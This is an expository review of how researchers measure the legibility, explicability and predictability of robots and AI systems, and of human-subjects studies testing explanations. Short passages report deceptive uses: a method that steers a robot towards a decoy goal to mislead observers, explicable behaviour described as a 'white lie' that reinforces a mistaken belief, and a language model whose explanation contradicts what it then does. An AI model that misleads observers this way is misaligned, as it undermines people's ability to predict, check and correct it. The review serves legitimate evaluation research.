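Suppose a robot's hand is 10 units from a green cup and 10 units from a red one, and the cups are about 3 units apart. The hand is going for the green cup. It can move straight towards it or bend away from the red cup to make the choice clear. An observer who expects short paths will ask how much of a detour the movement so far would be on the way to each cup. With cost equal to path length and both cups equally likely beforehand, Dragan and Srinivasa's model gives

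P(cup | movement so far) ∝ exp(−detour).

After the hand has moved 5 units, the two paths compare as follows:

| Path | Detour if the goal is green | Detour if the goal is red | Probability of green | Predictability, relative to straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the green cup | 0 | 0.4 | 60% | 100% |
| Bending away from the red cup | 0.2 | 1.1 | 71% | 82% |

Bending makes the goal clearer and the path less expected. The last column assumes the hand heads straight for the cup from there, and uses their predictability score, exp(−cost of the whole path). The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal over the whole movement, weighting the early part more. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) still uses it in this form, with path length as the cost.

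These percentages depend on the unit of distance. If we halved the unit, every detour would measure twice as long, and the straight path would give green a probability of 69% instead of 60%. Choosing a unit amounts to assuming how strongly the observer expects efficiency, and only experiments with people can show whether that assumption is right.

Dragan and Srinivasa ran an experiment with 432 people, who watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two nearby objects. Some participants drew the path they expected, then watched a video and rated from 1 to 7 how well it matched. On average, they rated the path meant to be predictable 0.8 points higher than the legible one. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and earlier correct guesses scored higher. They averaged 6.75 for the legible path and 5.73 for the predictable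 one, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. Both differences were in the direction the model predicted, but the effects were small.

The predictability score failed for HERB, because people found the curved path at least as expected as the straight one. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five new participants how they thought HERB would move, each imagined a different path. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object if it went straight. Another expected HERB to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would push against the other object for support. A single formula for what observers expect can't be right for all of them.

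A second experiment tested how far a robot should exaggerate its movement. Dragan and Srinivasa made seven versions of the dot's path, ranging from a direct route to a huge detour, and collected 297 usable responses. Legibility improved up to a moderate exaggeration and then levelled off. Most people who saw the biggest detour stopped the video very early or near the end, so Dragan and Srinivasa showed 90 others only the first half of the movement. Those who saw the moderate version were more confident and more often right than those who saw either extreme. People who saw the biggest detour were also more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither object, although the scene contained no third one.

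### Allowing for "something else"

The original legibility score has no room for that belief. It divides all the probability between the goals on a list, so an absurd detour can score well as long as it would be even more absurd for the other goals. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) argues that researchers have developed such measures in isolation, and that the measures need to cope with an open world, where people aren't there just to interpret behaviour in one specific way. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, allow for this by giving the observer one more hypothesis, namely that the agent is doing something the observer hasn't thought of. They treat this extra hypothesis as a random agent, which has a small and equal chance of doing anything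 at all. The observer starts with a belief about how likely each hypothesis is and updates it as the agent acts. Three measures follow:

- Explicability is how expected the behaviour is. It is the probability, given the behaviour so far, that the agent fits one of the observer's own hypotheses and not "something else".
- Legibility is how strongly a partial action reveals the goal. It is the probability that the observer now gives to the true goal (or to any other fact about the agent that matters).
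- Predictability is how well the observer can anticipate the remaining action. It is the probability that the observer gives to what the agent will in fact do next.

Say a nurse thinks the hospital robot is going either to the pharmacy (goal A) or to the ward (goal B), with a probability of 0.45 each, and leaves 0.10 for something else. The robot turns down a corridor. To update, she multiplies each probability by the likelihood of that turn under the hypothesis, then divides by the total. In one case the turn is fairly normal for a robot going to the pharmacy. In the other it is ten times less likely under both goals:

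| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of a normal turn | Updated probability | Likelihood of an odd turn | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pharmacy | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| B: ward | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Something else | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

After the normal turn, the probability that the robot is going to the pharmacy is 0.45 × 0.6 / (0.27 + 0.09 + 0.005) = 0.74. If that is where it is going, its legibility is 0.74 after the normal turn and 0.66 after the odd one, and its explicability falls from 0.99 to 0.88. Both turns favour the pharmacy over the ward by three to one, so without the third hypothesis the nurse would give the pharmacy 0.75 in either case and not notice anything strange. If the odd turn were ten times less likely still, the pharmacy would drop to 0.31 and "something else" would rise to 0.58. Sreedharan and colleagues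 conclude that inexplicable plans are also illegible.

Some newer scores leave out the third possibility. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) deals with robots that must respond immediately as they help a person steer, so it scores single actions instead of whole paths. The score depends only on the ratio between how likely the action would be under the inferred goal and how likely it would be under the goal most easily confused with it. This is quick to calculate, but the normal turn and the odd one get the same score because the ratio is three for both.

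To see how predictability differs from legibility, suppose the robot comes to a junction after the normal turn and goes left. The nurse would give this a probability of 0.9 if the robot were going to the pharmacy, 0.2 if it were going to the ward and 0.5 if it were doing something else. Her overall probability is the average of these, weighted by her updated beliefs about its goal, which is 0.72. If she already knew it was going to the pharmacy, the probability would be 0.9. This is closer to what Dragan and Srinivasa mean by predictability, because their observer knows the goal.

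The same route can also score high on one measure and low on another, as Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate with an office robot that may be delivering coffee or mail. The robot can move only left, right or down and never revisits a square. A route that is efficient for both errands is explicable but not legible, because it fits either one. A route that is efficient only for coffee is both explicable and legible. A third route is roundabout for both errands but leaves only one way to finish, so it is highly predictable even though the observer can't tell which errand the robot is on. A very long detour that rules out mail would get the highest score under the original legibility measure, but in the new framework it is mostly evidence that the robot is doing something else.

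Explicability also depends on what the robot could have done instead. Earlier definitions measured how far a plan was from the nearest plan the observer expected. Under the Bayesian definition, the same detour is more surprising in a building with a dozen better routes than in one with only one better route, which seems right.

The nurse's starting probability of 0.10 for "something else" is an assumption. Dragan and Srinivasa's follow-up with 90 people supports including that hypothesis, but it doesn't show how likely people think it is before the robot moves.

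### The same conduct from different causes

All three measures depend only on what the robot does, what the observer believes and, for legibility, what the goal is. Two robots that make the same trip to the pharmacy in front of the same nurse therefore get the same scores. One may have gone there because it read the order correctly, and the other because it misread the order in a way that happened to send it there. The nurse correctly infers that the second robot's goal is the pharmacy, but the next misread order could send the robot to the wrong place.

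Persiani and Hellström, in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, show how separate conduct and mechanism can be. Their method makes an agent more legible after training, without changing how it was trained or how it works underneath. The agent already has a value for each possible action. The method lowers that value if the action would leave an observer unsure which policy the agent is following:

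new value = original value + α × log(probability that the observer infers the right policy).

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and α sets how much legibility matters. The logarithm is negative for any probability below 1, so the less revealing an action is, the more value it loses. Suppose α = 1, going forward is worth 10.5 and going left is worth 10, and an observer would identify the policy with a probability of 0.4 after the forward move and 0.9 after the left one. The new values are 9.6 and 9.9, so the agent goes left. In a small grid with three possible goals, agents that used this method approached their goal along walls that ruled out the other goals. This made their movements easier to read, but not the values they acted on. The observer in this experiment was also a copy of the agent's own model, not a person.

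The same mathematics can mislead observers. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) replaces the true goal in the formula with a decoy, so the robot moves towards the decoy before curving to its real destination. Anyone who knows the true goal can calculate that this path is illegible. But Sreedharan and colleagues point out that the person watching can't tell whether the behaviour is leading them to a true conclusion or a false one.

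Explicability doesn't even require the observer to be right. If people understood an agent correctly, they would expect it to do what is best, so it has to make an effort to be explicable only when they misunderstand it. If it acts as they expect, it reinforces their mistake. Sreedharan and colleagues call this a white lie, and suggest restricting the agent to plans that are already optimal for it, so that it lies only by omission. Suppose the nurse believes that the hospital robot follows the painted line on the floor. A robot that stayed on the line to avoid surprising her would score well on explicability, but she would be unprepared when it had to leave the line to get round a trolley.

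*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites studies in which legible motion also increased people's trust in a robot, their comfort and their sense of safety. That is good if the robot is trustworthy, but the score doesn't measure whether it is.

Explicability can rise while a fault goes uncorrected. Sreedharan and colleagues cite a hypothesis that inexplicable behaviour surprises people less after the first time, partly because they form a new idea of the agent that accounts for it. When the hospital robot first stops in an empty corridor, the nurse suspects that something is wrong. By the twentieth time, she is no longer surprised because she thinks of it as a robot that stops in that corridor, but it is still mistaking glare for an obstacle.

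## Experiments in which people predict or check a system

On a cloudy day there is no glare in the corridor, so the robot will drive straight through. The nurse, who now expects it to stop there, will predict wrongly. An engineer who knows that glare makes the robot stop will predict correctly. A prediction test can distinguish the nurse's understanding from the engineer's only if it includes a cloudy day.

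Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe five things that researchers can measure when people use explanations to debug an agent. They have in mind agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and learns which ones bring the most reward over time. In their view, researchers too often ask participants for their opinion of an explanation and too rarely test what they can do with it. Applied to the hospital robot, the five measurements look like this:

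| Test | Question for the participant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Will it turn left, turn right or go straight on? | Often easy to guess, and one step reveals little about a task with thousands of steps |
| Goal | Is it delivering medicine, collecting laundry or going to its charger? | Researchers must train a separate agent for each goal |
| Sub-goal | What is it trying to do in the next minute? | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal |
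| Change needed | What would you change in the corridor to make it drive on? | Finding the smallest change that works takes a lot of computation |
| Time taken | Any of the above, with a timer running | Very noisy |

The sub-goal test lacks the main advantage of prediction tests, an answer that anyone can check. Two researchers who see the robot roll towards the lifts may record different sub-goals, such as "reach the lifts" and "get out of the porter's way", and the software may contain nothing that corresponds to either. Response times are easy to record but hard to interpret, because a slow answer may come from a confusing explanation or a careful participant.

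The choice of test also limits which explanations researchers can evaluate. If the robot's screen reads "Turning left at the lifts", a nurse can pass the next-action test just by reading the screen. Gyevnar and Towers point out that researchers using this test would have to leave the next action out of the explanation, even though some users may need it. The goal test has a similar problem with explanations that state the goal, as does the change test with explanations that describe what would have altered the action.

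### The gain from an explanation

To find out what an explanation adds, researchers compare people's predictions with and without it:

gain = P(correct with the explanation) − P(correct without it).

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) calculates this difference by having the same people make predictions before and after they see explanations. This keeps differences between people from affecting the result, but participants may also improve through practice. Randomly assigning people to separate groups avoids that problem but requires more participants.

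The gain depends on how much room there was to improve. If an explanation raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, the gain is 20 percentage points. If it raises accuracy from 90% to 95%, the gain is only 5 points, although it has eliminated half of the mistakes in both cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = gain ÷ (1 − P(correct without the explanation)).

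This gives 0.5 in both cases. The formula has the same form as the correction for guessing, but its baseline is people's accuracy without the explanation. The result becomes unstable when that accuracy is already high. At 98%, one more correct answer in 100 raises the normalised gain by 0.5.

Mayne and colleagues used this measure on explanations that 18 language models gave for their own answers. For example, a model would say whether a patient had heart disease and explain why. A predictor then had to say how the model would answer for another patient who differed in one or two details. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls this design counterfactual simulation, although Doshi-Velez and Kim used that term for asking what would have to change to get a different output. The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, a normalised gain of 0.11 to 0.365.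 However, the predictors were five language models rather than people, some of them among the 18.

Even when explanations improve predictions on average, some can make them worse. In one case, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that it would avoid active measures when the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, contrary to that explanation. In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

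### Checking a robot's rules

Someone approving a robot for service has to decide whether its rules could ever allow unacceptable behavior, which requires more than predicting its next move. Engineers sometimes write such rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true throughout a period or at some point during it. Researchers often describe these rules as interpretable because every statement has a precise meaning and an English translation.

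Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked for evidence that temporal logic is interpretable. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed it was. Three cited relevant social science, but none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

They then tested it on 62 adults, some of whom knew formal logic well. In a game of capture the flag on a grid, blue robots had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red robots. Participants saw the starting positions and a specification, a set of rules that the blue team's plans had to obey. They decided whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. They could answer that the specification was valid, that it was invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or that it was invalid because it allowed blue to lose. Each person judged 30 specifications after a tutorial and practice questions.

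Suppose the rules require the robot to stay at least two squares from any red robot for the first 20 moves, reach the flag by move 30 and be home by move 50. This specification is invalid because a robot could obey it and still bump into a red robot on move 25. Participants had to look for such failures, because a plan that obeyed the rules and won, though easy to imagine, did not prove the specification valid.

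On average, participants got 13.6 out of 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking one of the three answers at random would have scored 33%, and always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. The corrected score is therefore 0.18 if the baseline is random guessing and −0.10 if it is always answering "valid". The second baseline is a little harsh, because participants had no way of knowing that half of the specifications were valid.

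Participants answered "valid" more often than not, both when a specification was valid and when it allowed blue to lose. A person who always answered "valid" would approve every dangerous robot. Siu and colleagues call this tendency an affirmation bias, and suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

A single accuracy figure can't reveal such a bias, and it also depends on the mix of cases. For example, a safety inspector who approves 70% of valid specifications but rejects only 20% of invalid ones would score 45% if half of the specifications were valid, 65% if 90% were, and 25% if 10% were, with no change in her ability. An operator who wants to know how many unsafe robots she would let through needs her accuracy on invalid specifications, so researchers should report accuracy on valid and invalid cases separately.

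Siu and colleagues presented the specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Neither format nor complexity, which ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, significantly predicted accuracy. Unfamiliar notation can't have been the whole problem, because the English text contained none. The result for complexity is less conclusive, because accuracy fell slightly as complexity rose and even the longest specifications were short by the standards of real robots. People more familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.28.

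The same laboratory, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, tried to improve on this by making people work through examples. In a second paper, called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) divided most of their 55 participants into three groups. One group only judged the specifications. The other two had to draw three winning paths that obeyed the rules before they could answer "valid", or one losing path that obeyed them before they could answer "invalid". For one of these two groups, software checked that each path obeyed the rules.

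Participants averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Those who drew nothing scored 62%, and the two drawing groups scored 66% and 67%, which is not a significant difference. The drawing groups took 36 and 40 minutes on average, compared with 20 minutes for the others. The increase from 45% in the earlier experiment overstates the improvement, because this time there were only two possible answers and guessing would score 50%. Corrected for guessing, the score rose from 0.18 to 0.30. Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who had given up on the task.

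Drawing paths may even have encouraged some mistakes. When a specification was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with paths that obeyed the rules. This makes sense, because a person can draw three winning paths and still miss the losing one. One participant had the better strategy of imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers and compliance officers, and having software show people borderline cases.

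### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Siu and colleagues measured accuracy and confidence, so they could have missed complexity that slowed people down without making their answers less accurate. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, had already found this pattern in six experiments. They wrote sets of rules by hand, like those a machine might learn. The rules described what imaginary aliens liked to eat or which medicines they needed, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. One rule might be that a grumpy alien wants dairy products on rainy days.

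Lage and colleagues asked participants to predict what the system would recommend, check whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or decide whether changing one fact would alter the outcome. They told participants to aim for accuracy first and speed second.

New concepts slowed people down the most. A set of rules might define "bad mood" as "grumpy or tired" and then use the new term in later rules. Each additional concept added about 6 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, compared with about 1 second for each additional line. Repeating terms more often had no significant effect on this time. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, probably because people took the extra time they needed.

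People were about 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the conditions each time than when they used named concepts, even though this made the lines longer. Lage and colleagues suggest that definitions may make a set of rules harder to scan. This is a problem for Rosenfeld's feature count, because an analyst could improve that score by defining new concepts while making the explanation slower to use.

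Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions. The exclusions were meant to remove people who were rushing through for the money, but they also limit the results to people who could already follow the rules, and they probably raised the accuracy scores. The two yes-or-no tasks had equal numbers of each answer, which was a good safeguard against guessing.

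### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether people could work out what a trained agent was trying to do, which is a different task from following a set of rules. They used Ms. Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts, and can eat the ghosts for a short time after eating an energy pill. They trained four agents with different rewards, so that one tried to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life as quickly as possible.

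They recruited 100 people online. Each question showed a moment from the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, and participants had to pick the agent's goal from the four. They answered four questions for each of four explanation methods and also rated how well each method helped them understand the goal:

| Explanation | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
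|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 0.37 | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 0.13 | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 0.05 | 3.50 |
| Heat map of what most influenced its next action | 22.5% | −0.03 | 3.23 |

Guessing would give 25%, so the corrected score is (accuracy − 0.25) ÷ 0.75. The experiment had no group without explanations, but each moment from the game appeared equally often with each of the four goals, so anyone who ignored the explanation would average 25%. The corrected score is therefore also the normalised gain.

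The last two methods scored so close to 25% that guessing could account for the results. The forecast of rewards did better, but mainly because of a shortcut. The agent that tried to lose a life received a negative reward for every step it stayed alive, while the other three received only positive rewards, so participants could identify it by the minus sign. They were right about that agent 50.5% of the time and about the others an average of about 30% of the time. Many people must have missed the shortcut, since someone who used the sign and otherwise guessed would have scored 50% overall. If all four goals had had positive rewards, this method would probably have scored much closer to chance.

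When the explanation was the sentence describing the next action, participants chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers, perhaps because it seemed a natural thing for a player to want. Their 46.5% accuracy when the goal was to survive partly reflects this preference. They would have been right about 36% of the time on that goal even if their choices had been unrelated to the explanations. On the other three goals they averaged about 23%.

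The heat map seems to have misled people consistently, since the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that people assumed the network would look at the same things they would when pursuing a goal.

The most successful explanation was footage of what the agent did. It gave no information about how the network reached its decisions, so it would be a poor explanation of the mechanism. Participants recognised the agent that hunted ghosts much more often (69.3%) than the one that ate dots (40.5%), which they often mistook for the ghost hunter.

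This ranking would not hold for other tests. The sentence describing the next action was almost useless for identifying goals, but it would give readers nearly full marks on a test of predicting that action. Towers also helped develop three of the four methods, including the two that did best, so it would be good for another laboratory to repeat the comparison. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that they asked only four questions per method, that some participants found the instructions confusing, that they did not check whether people were still paying attention, and that the agents sometimes played badly.

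### Feeling able to predict a system

The ratings in the table were a poor guide to accuracy. Participants thought they understood the sentence about the next action almost as well as the video, but they were 24 points less accurate with the sentence. They rated the forecast of rewards lowest, though their accuracy with it was the second highest.

People's confidence in an answer was a better guide to its accuracy with some explanations than with others. With the video, accuracy was 31% when people felt unconfident and 60% when they felt very confident. With the sentence, the figures were 29% and 21%. A hospital that collected only confidence ratings could not tell which pattern applied to its robot.

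Siu and colleagues found much the same with logical specifications. People were barely more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, and the 13 participants who knew formal methods well were highly confident either way. Participants also preferred the English text to the formulas and trees, although it didn't make them significantly more accurate. Experts might therefore confidently tell a manufacturer that its specifications are clear and still miss an unsafe one.

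Explanations can increase confidence much more than accuracy. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict how the language model GPT-4 would answer a yes-or-no question, given its answer to a related one. Participants made each prediction first without GPT-4's explanation of the original answer, then with it. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct answers in 700. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time. A group that answered twice without explanations would have shown whether it did.

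These mismatches might be due to crude questionnaires. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a better one, with six statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." People rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7, and the score is the average. Schuff and colleagues chose the six from 60 candidates with the help of experts, interviews and a trial with 200 people. Answers to the six statements are highly consistent with one another.

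They then gave another 200 people a program that judges whether restaurant reviews are positive by adding up scores for the words. The program makes systematic errors, such as treating "don't" differently from "do not". Participants saw 20 of its decisions, predicted its decisions on new sentences and filled in the questionnaire. The correlation between how predictable they found the program and how well they predicted it was 0.05, practically zero. In a statistical model that allowed for trust and other factors, however, people with higher scores on the scale predicted somewhat better, and people who trusted the program more predicted it worse.

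People's confidence that they could predict the program and the accuracy of their predictions responded to different things. Some participants saw the importance of each word as a heat map, and others saw the same numbers as a bar chart. People with the heat map felt better able to predict the program, but their predictions were not detectably more accurate. In other versions, Schuff and colleagues added random noise to the word scores. Accuracy fell, but people did not report feeling any less able to predict the program. With only 25 people in each noisy version, the study could have missed a small drop in that feeling.

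Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants relied on their own opinion of each review and overestimated how well they understood the program. This fits the earlier trial, in which an imaginary program sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B. Participants would have had no opinion of their own about which class a shape belonged in, and their ratings did reflect how predictable the program was.

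Self-report measures are still useful. A nurse who finds a robot unpredictable may refuse to work with it even if she can predict it well in a test, and only a questionnaire would reveal why. Schuff and colleagues recommend measuring both the feeling and the ability, and Gyevnar and Towers also see a role for both.

### Explanations that contain the answer

Explanations written in sentences often give away the answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) tested this by asking a language model to predict the answer from the explanation alone, without the question. The model succeeded for about 85% of the human-written explanations in one standard collection and about 97% of those in another.

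The paper proposes to separate explanations that give away the answer from those that don't, then average the two groups' mean gains with equal weight. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations give away the answer and produce an average gain of 40 points, while the other ten produce an average gain of 5 points. The ordinary average is 36.5 points, but the adjusted one is (40 + 5) ÷ 2, or 22.5. The adjustment reduces the larger group's weight from 90% to 50%, but that group still contributes 20 of the 22.5 points. The adjusted score could also be quite unreliable, because half its weight rests on only ten explanations.

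Another solution is to explain one case and ask about a different one, as both Mayne and colleagues and Hong and Roth did. Given the explanation "I stopped because of glare from the floor", the nurse still has to work out what the robot will do when somebody lowers the blind.

### Cases that decide the result

When people are asked to predict a system's answer in a different case, the choice of case can matter more than the explanation. Hong and Roth rewrote the original questions in seven ways. For example, they replaced a word with a near synonym, changed "all" to "some" or added a relevant fact. Without explanations, people's accuracy at predicting GPT-4's answers ranged from 36% for one kind of rewriting to 82% for another. Adding explanations changed accuracy much less, from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6. Each of these figures is based on 100 answers, so ranking the seven kinds by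 gain would be unwise. But a researcher could easily make people look good or bad at predicting GPT-4 by choosing which kinds of rewriting to use.

Mayne and colleagues describe several ways to choose test cases badly. Changing only one detail at a time doesn't test whether people understand how details combine. Inserting random words or altering details carelessly can produce cases that would never occur, such as a cancer patient with a medically inconsistent record. Cases that are too different from the original test whether people know things the explanation had no reason to include. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, its explanation compares their weights, and the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, people need to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which a good explanation of the first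 answer won't include.

They solved this by using real records that differed from the original in at most two details. This keeps the cases realistic but also makes them ordinary. A hospital would do better to test ordinary and dangerous cases separately and report a score for each, as with valid and invalid specifications.

### Participants who are not the users

Most researchers have not tested their explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a database search. Of these, 253 mentioned something like a user evaluation in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, did report a study with people. The true share is almost certainly higher, because the search would miss any paper that described its participants only in the main text. Suh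 and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had an evaluation with users. They argue that even if their figure were ten times too low, the share would still be only 7%.

Many of the 128 studies were weak. In some, researchers asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or compared the method with an alternative that had obvious errors. Thirteen studies didn't report how many people took part. Many used students to test tools meant for pilots or doctors, and several had only two or three experts.

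Recruiting the intended users isn't always practical, and it matters more for some questions than for others. Lage and colleagues studied how people read rules, and there is no obvious reason why nurses would read them very differently from other careful readers. But a nurse knows where trolleys usually stand and when the corridor is busy. That knowledge may help the nurse predict what a delivery robot will do better than a volunteer could, or it may create expectations that mislead the nurse.

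Researchers can use language models instead of people to make thousands of predictions quickly, as Mayne and colleagues did. Hong and Roth compared language models with people. GPT-4's explanations raised human accuracy by 2 points, while explanations from GPT-4 and two other models raised the accuracy of a weaker language model by about 31 points and that of a stronger one by about 15. The language-model averages cover more questions than the human study did, so the comparison is rough. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, when coin tosses would match half the time. The gains that Mayne and colleagues measured may therefore be evidence that the explanations contain useful information, but they are not an estimate of how much a doctor would learn from reading them.

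## Experiments that measure task performance with and without explanations

Task-performance experiments measure how well people work, rather than what they learn from an explanation, as prediction tests do. Researchers give people a job, show explanations to some of them, and compare the results. Job performance is closer to what a hospital wants to know, but it can improve without any gain in understanding, as it did for the porter who got the robot moving with a push.

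### A better system that people find harder to follow

The system's own score is the least informative measure of interpretability, because it can rise while interpretability falls. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, studied the reasoning traces of DeepSeek's R1, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Developers often train smaller models on these traces. Bhambri and colleagues asked whether the traces have to make sense to people to be good training material.

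In one experiment, researchers trained copies of four small models, two from the Llama family and two from the Qwen family, to answer questions about which facts in a person's life were true at the same time. The copies were trained on four kinds of reasoning: traces from DeepSeek's R1, short summaries of those traces, explanations that another model wrote afterwards, and traces that a program assembled from the relevant facts. On 950 new questions, R1's traces produced the highest accuracy in three of the four models. The program's traces produced the lowest accuracy, even though they were always correct.

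Bhambri and colleagues then showed each kind of reasoning to 25 people, who rated it from 1 to 5:

| | R1's traces | Summaries | Later explanations | Program's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Fits the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mentally demanding | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustrating | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

R1's traces had the highest accuracy of the four, but people gave them the lowest average rating for interpretability, 3.4. Accuracy was therefore not a reliable sign of interpretability in this comparison.

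The experiment is limited because it relied on self-reported ratings and didn't ask participants to predict anything. Participants also rated the training material, not the reasoning of the models trained on it, so we don't know whether the more accurate models were harder to understand. R1's traces are very long, which might explain both why models learned more from them and why people found them tiring.

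### Predicting a model, following it and correcting it

A cleaner experiment keeps the system's performance fixed and changes only what people see of it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) did this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Rosenfeld cites this study to show that more detailed explanations can hurt performance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices. Some people also saw the model's formula, while others saw the model as a black box, and the model used either two or eight features of each apartment.

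In the first experiment, participants practised on 10 apartments and learned the real price of each. For 12 new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. Another group estimated the prices without a model. The design separates three abilities that people often treat as one.

People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output best. People who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, behind even those who saw no formula.

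Being able to predict the model did not make people follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, people given the two-feature formula strayed about as far from the model's predictions as people given the eight-feature black box. Having a model made people's estimates more accurate, but on average they would have done better still by copying its predictions.

The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. The other three experiments looked into why:

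| Experiment | People | What was new | Predicting the model | Following it | Correcting its mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Better with the short formula | No difference | Worse with a formula |
| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the whole US | Better with the short formula | No difference | Worse with a formula |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before they saw the model | Not tested | No difference | No difference |
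| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Not tested | Not tested | Worse with a formula, but no significant difference with the warning |

For the third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a measure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who first guesses $800,000, learns that the model predicts $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of 0.5. The weight did not differ significantly between the short formula and the long black box either.

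Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. People who had just worked out the model's inflated price may also have stuck to it. The fourth experiment supports the first explanation, because a line of text saying that the apartment was unusual removed the disadvantage. Transparency stopped people from catching errors in the other three experiments, where nothing drew their attention to what was odd. Those experiments tested only lay participants, one simple model and one kind of mistake, so they don't show that transparency generally has this effect.

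The prediction result matters more here because the people who understood the model best, according to a fair test, performed the task no better than the others.

### Seven kinds of explanation

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) compared more types of explanation, with 286 people in eight groups. Participants read short passages about imaginary people and answered multiple-choice questions about them. A virtual robot suggested an answer to each question, and five of its 14 suggestions were wrong. Seven groups also got an explanation, such as a decision tree, the probability of each answer, three similar cases or a sentence about what would have changed the answer. The eighth group got only the suggestions.

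The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, time taken, trust in the robot or how often they complied with its suggestions. However, with about 36 people in each group, a difference between two groups had to be nearly half a standard deviation to count as significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

People's ratings did differ. Silva and colleagues wrote a 30-item questionnaire on how well participants understood the explanations and could use them, with scores from 30 to 210. Participants gave an average score of 177 to sentences about what would have changed the answer and 145 to probabilities. Those who received no explanations gave an average of 158, although one item was "The explanations were useful." Because this is higher than the score for probabilities, the questionnaire evidently measures something besides the explanations.

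Higher ratings were associated with more trust (a correlation of 0.56) and slightly better accuracy (0.15). Ratings account for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy, and better accuracy may have led to higher ratings. Participants saw a running total of their correct answers before they filled in the questionnaire, so those who had done well may have felt more positive about the robot.

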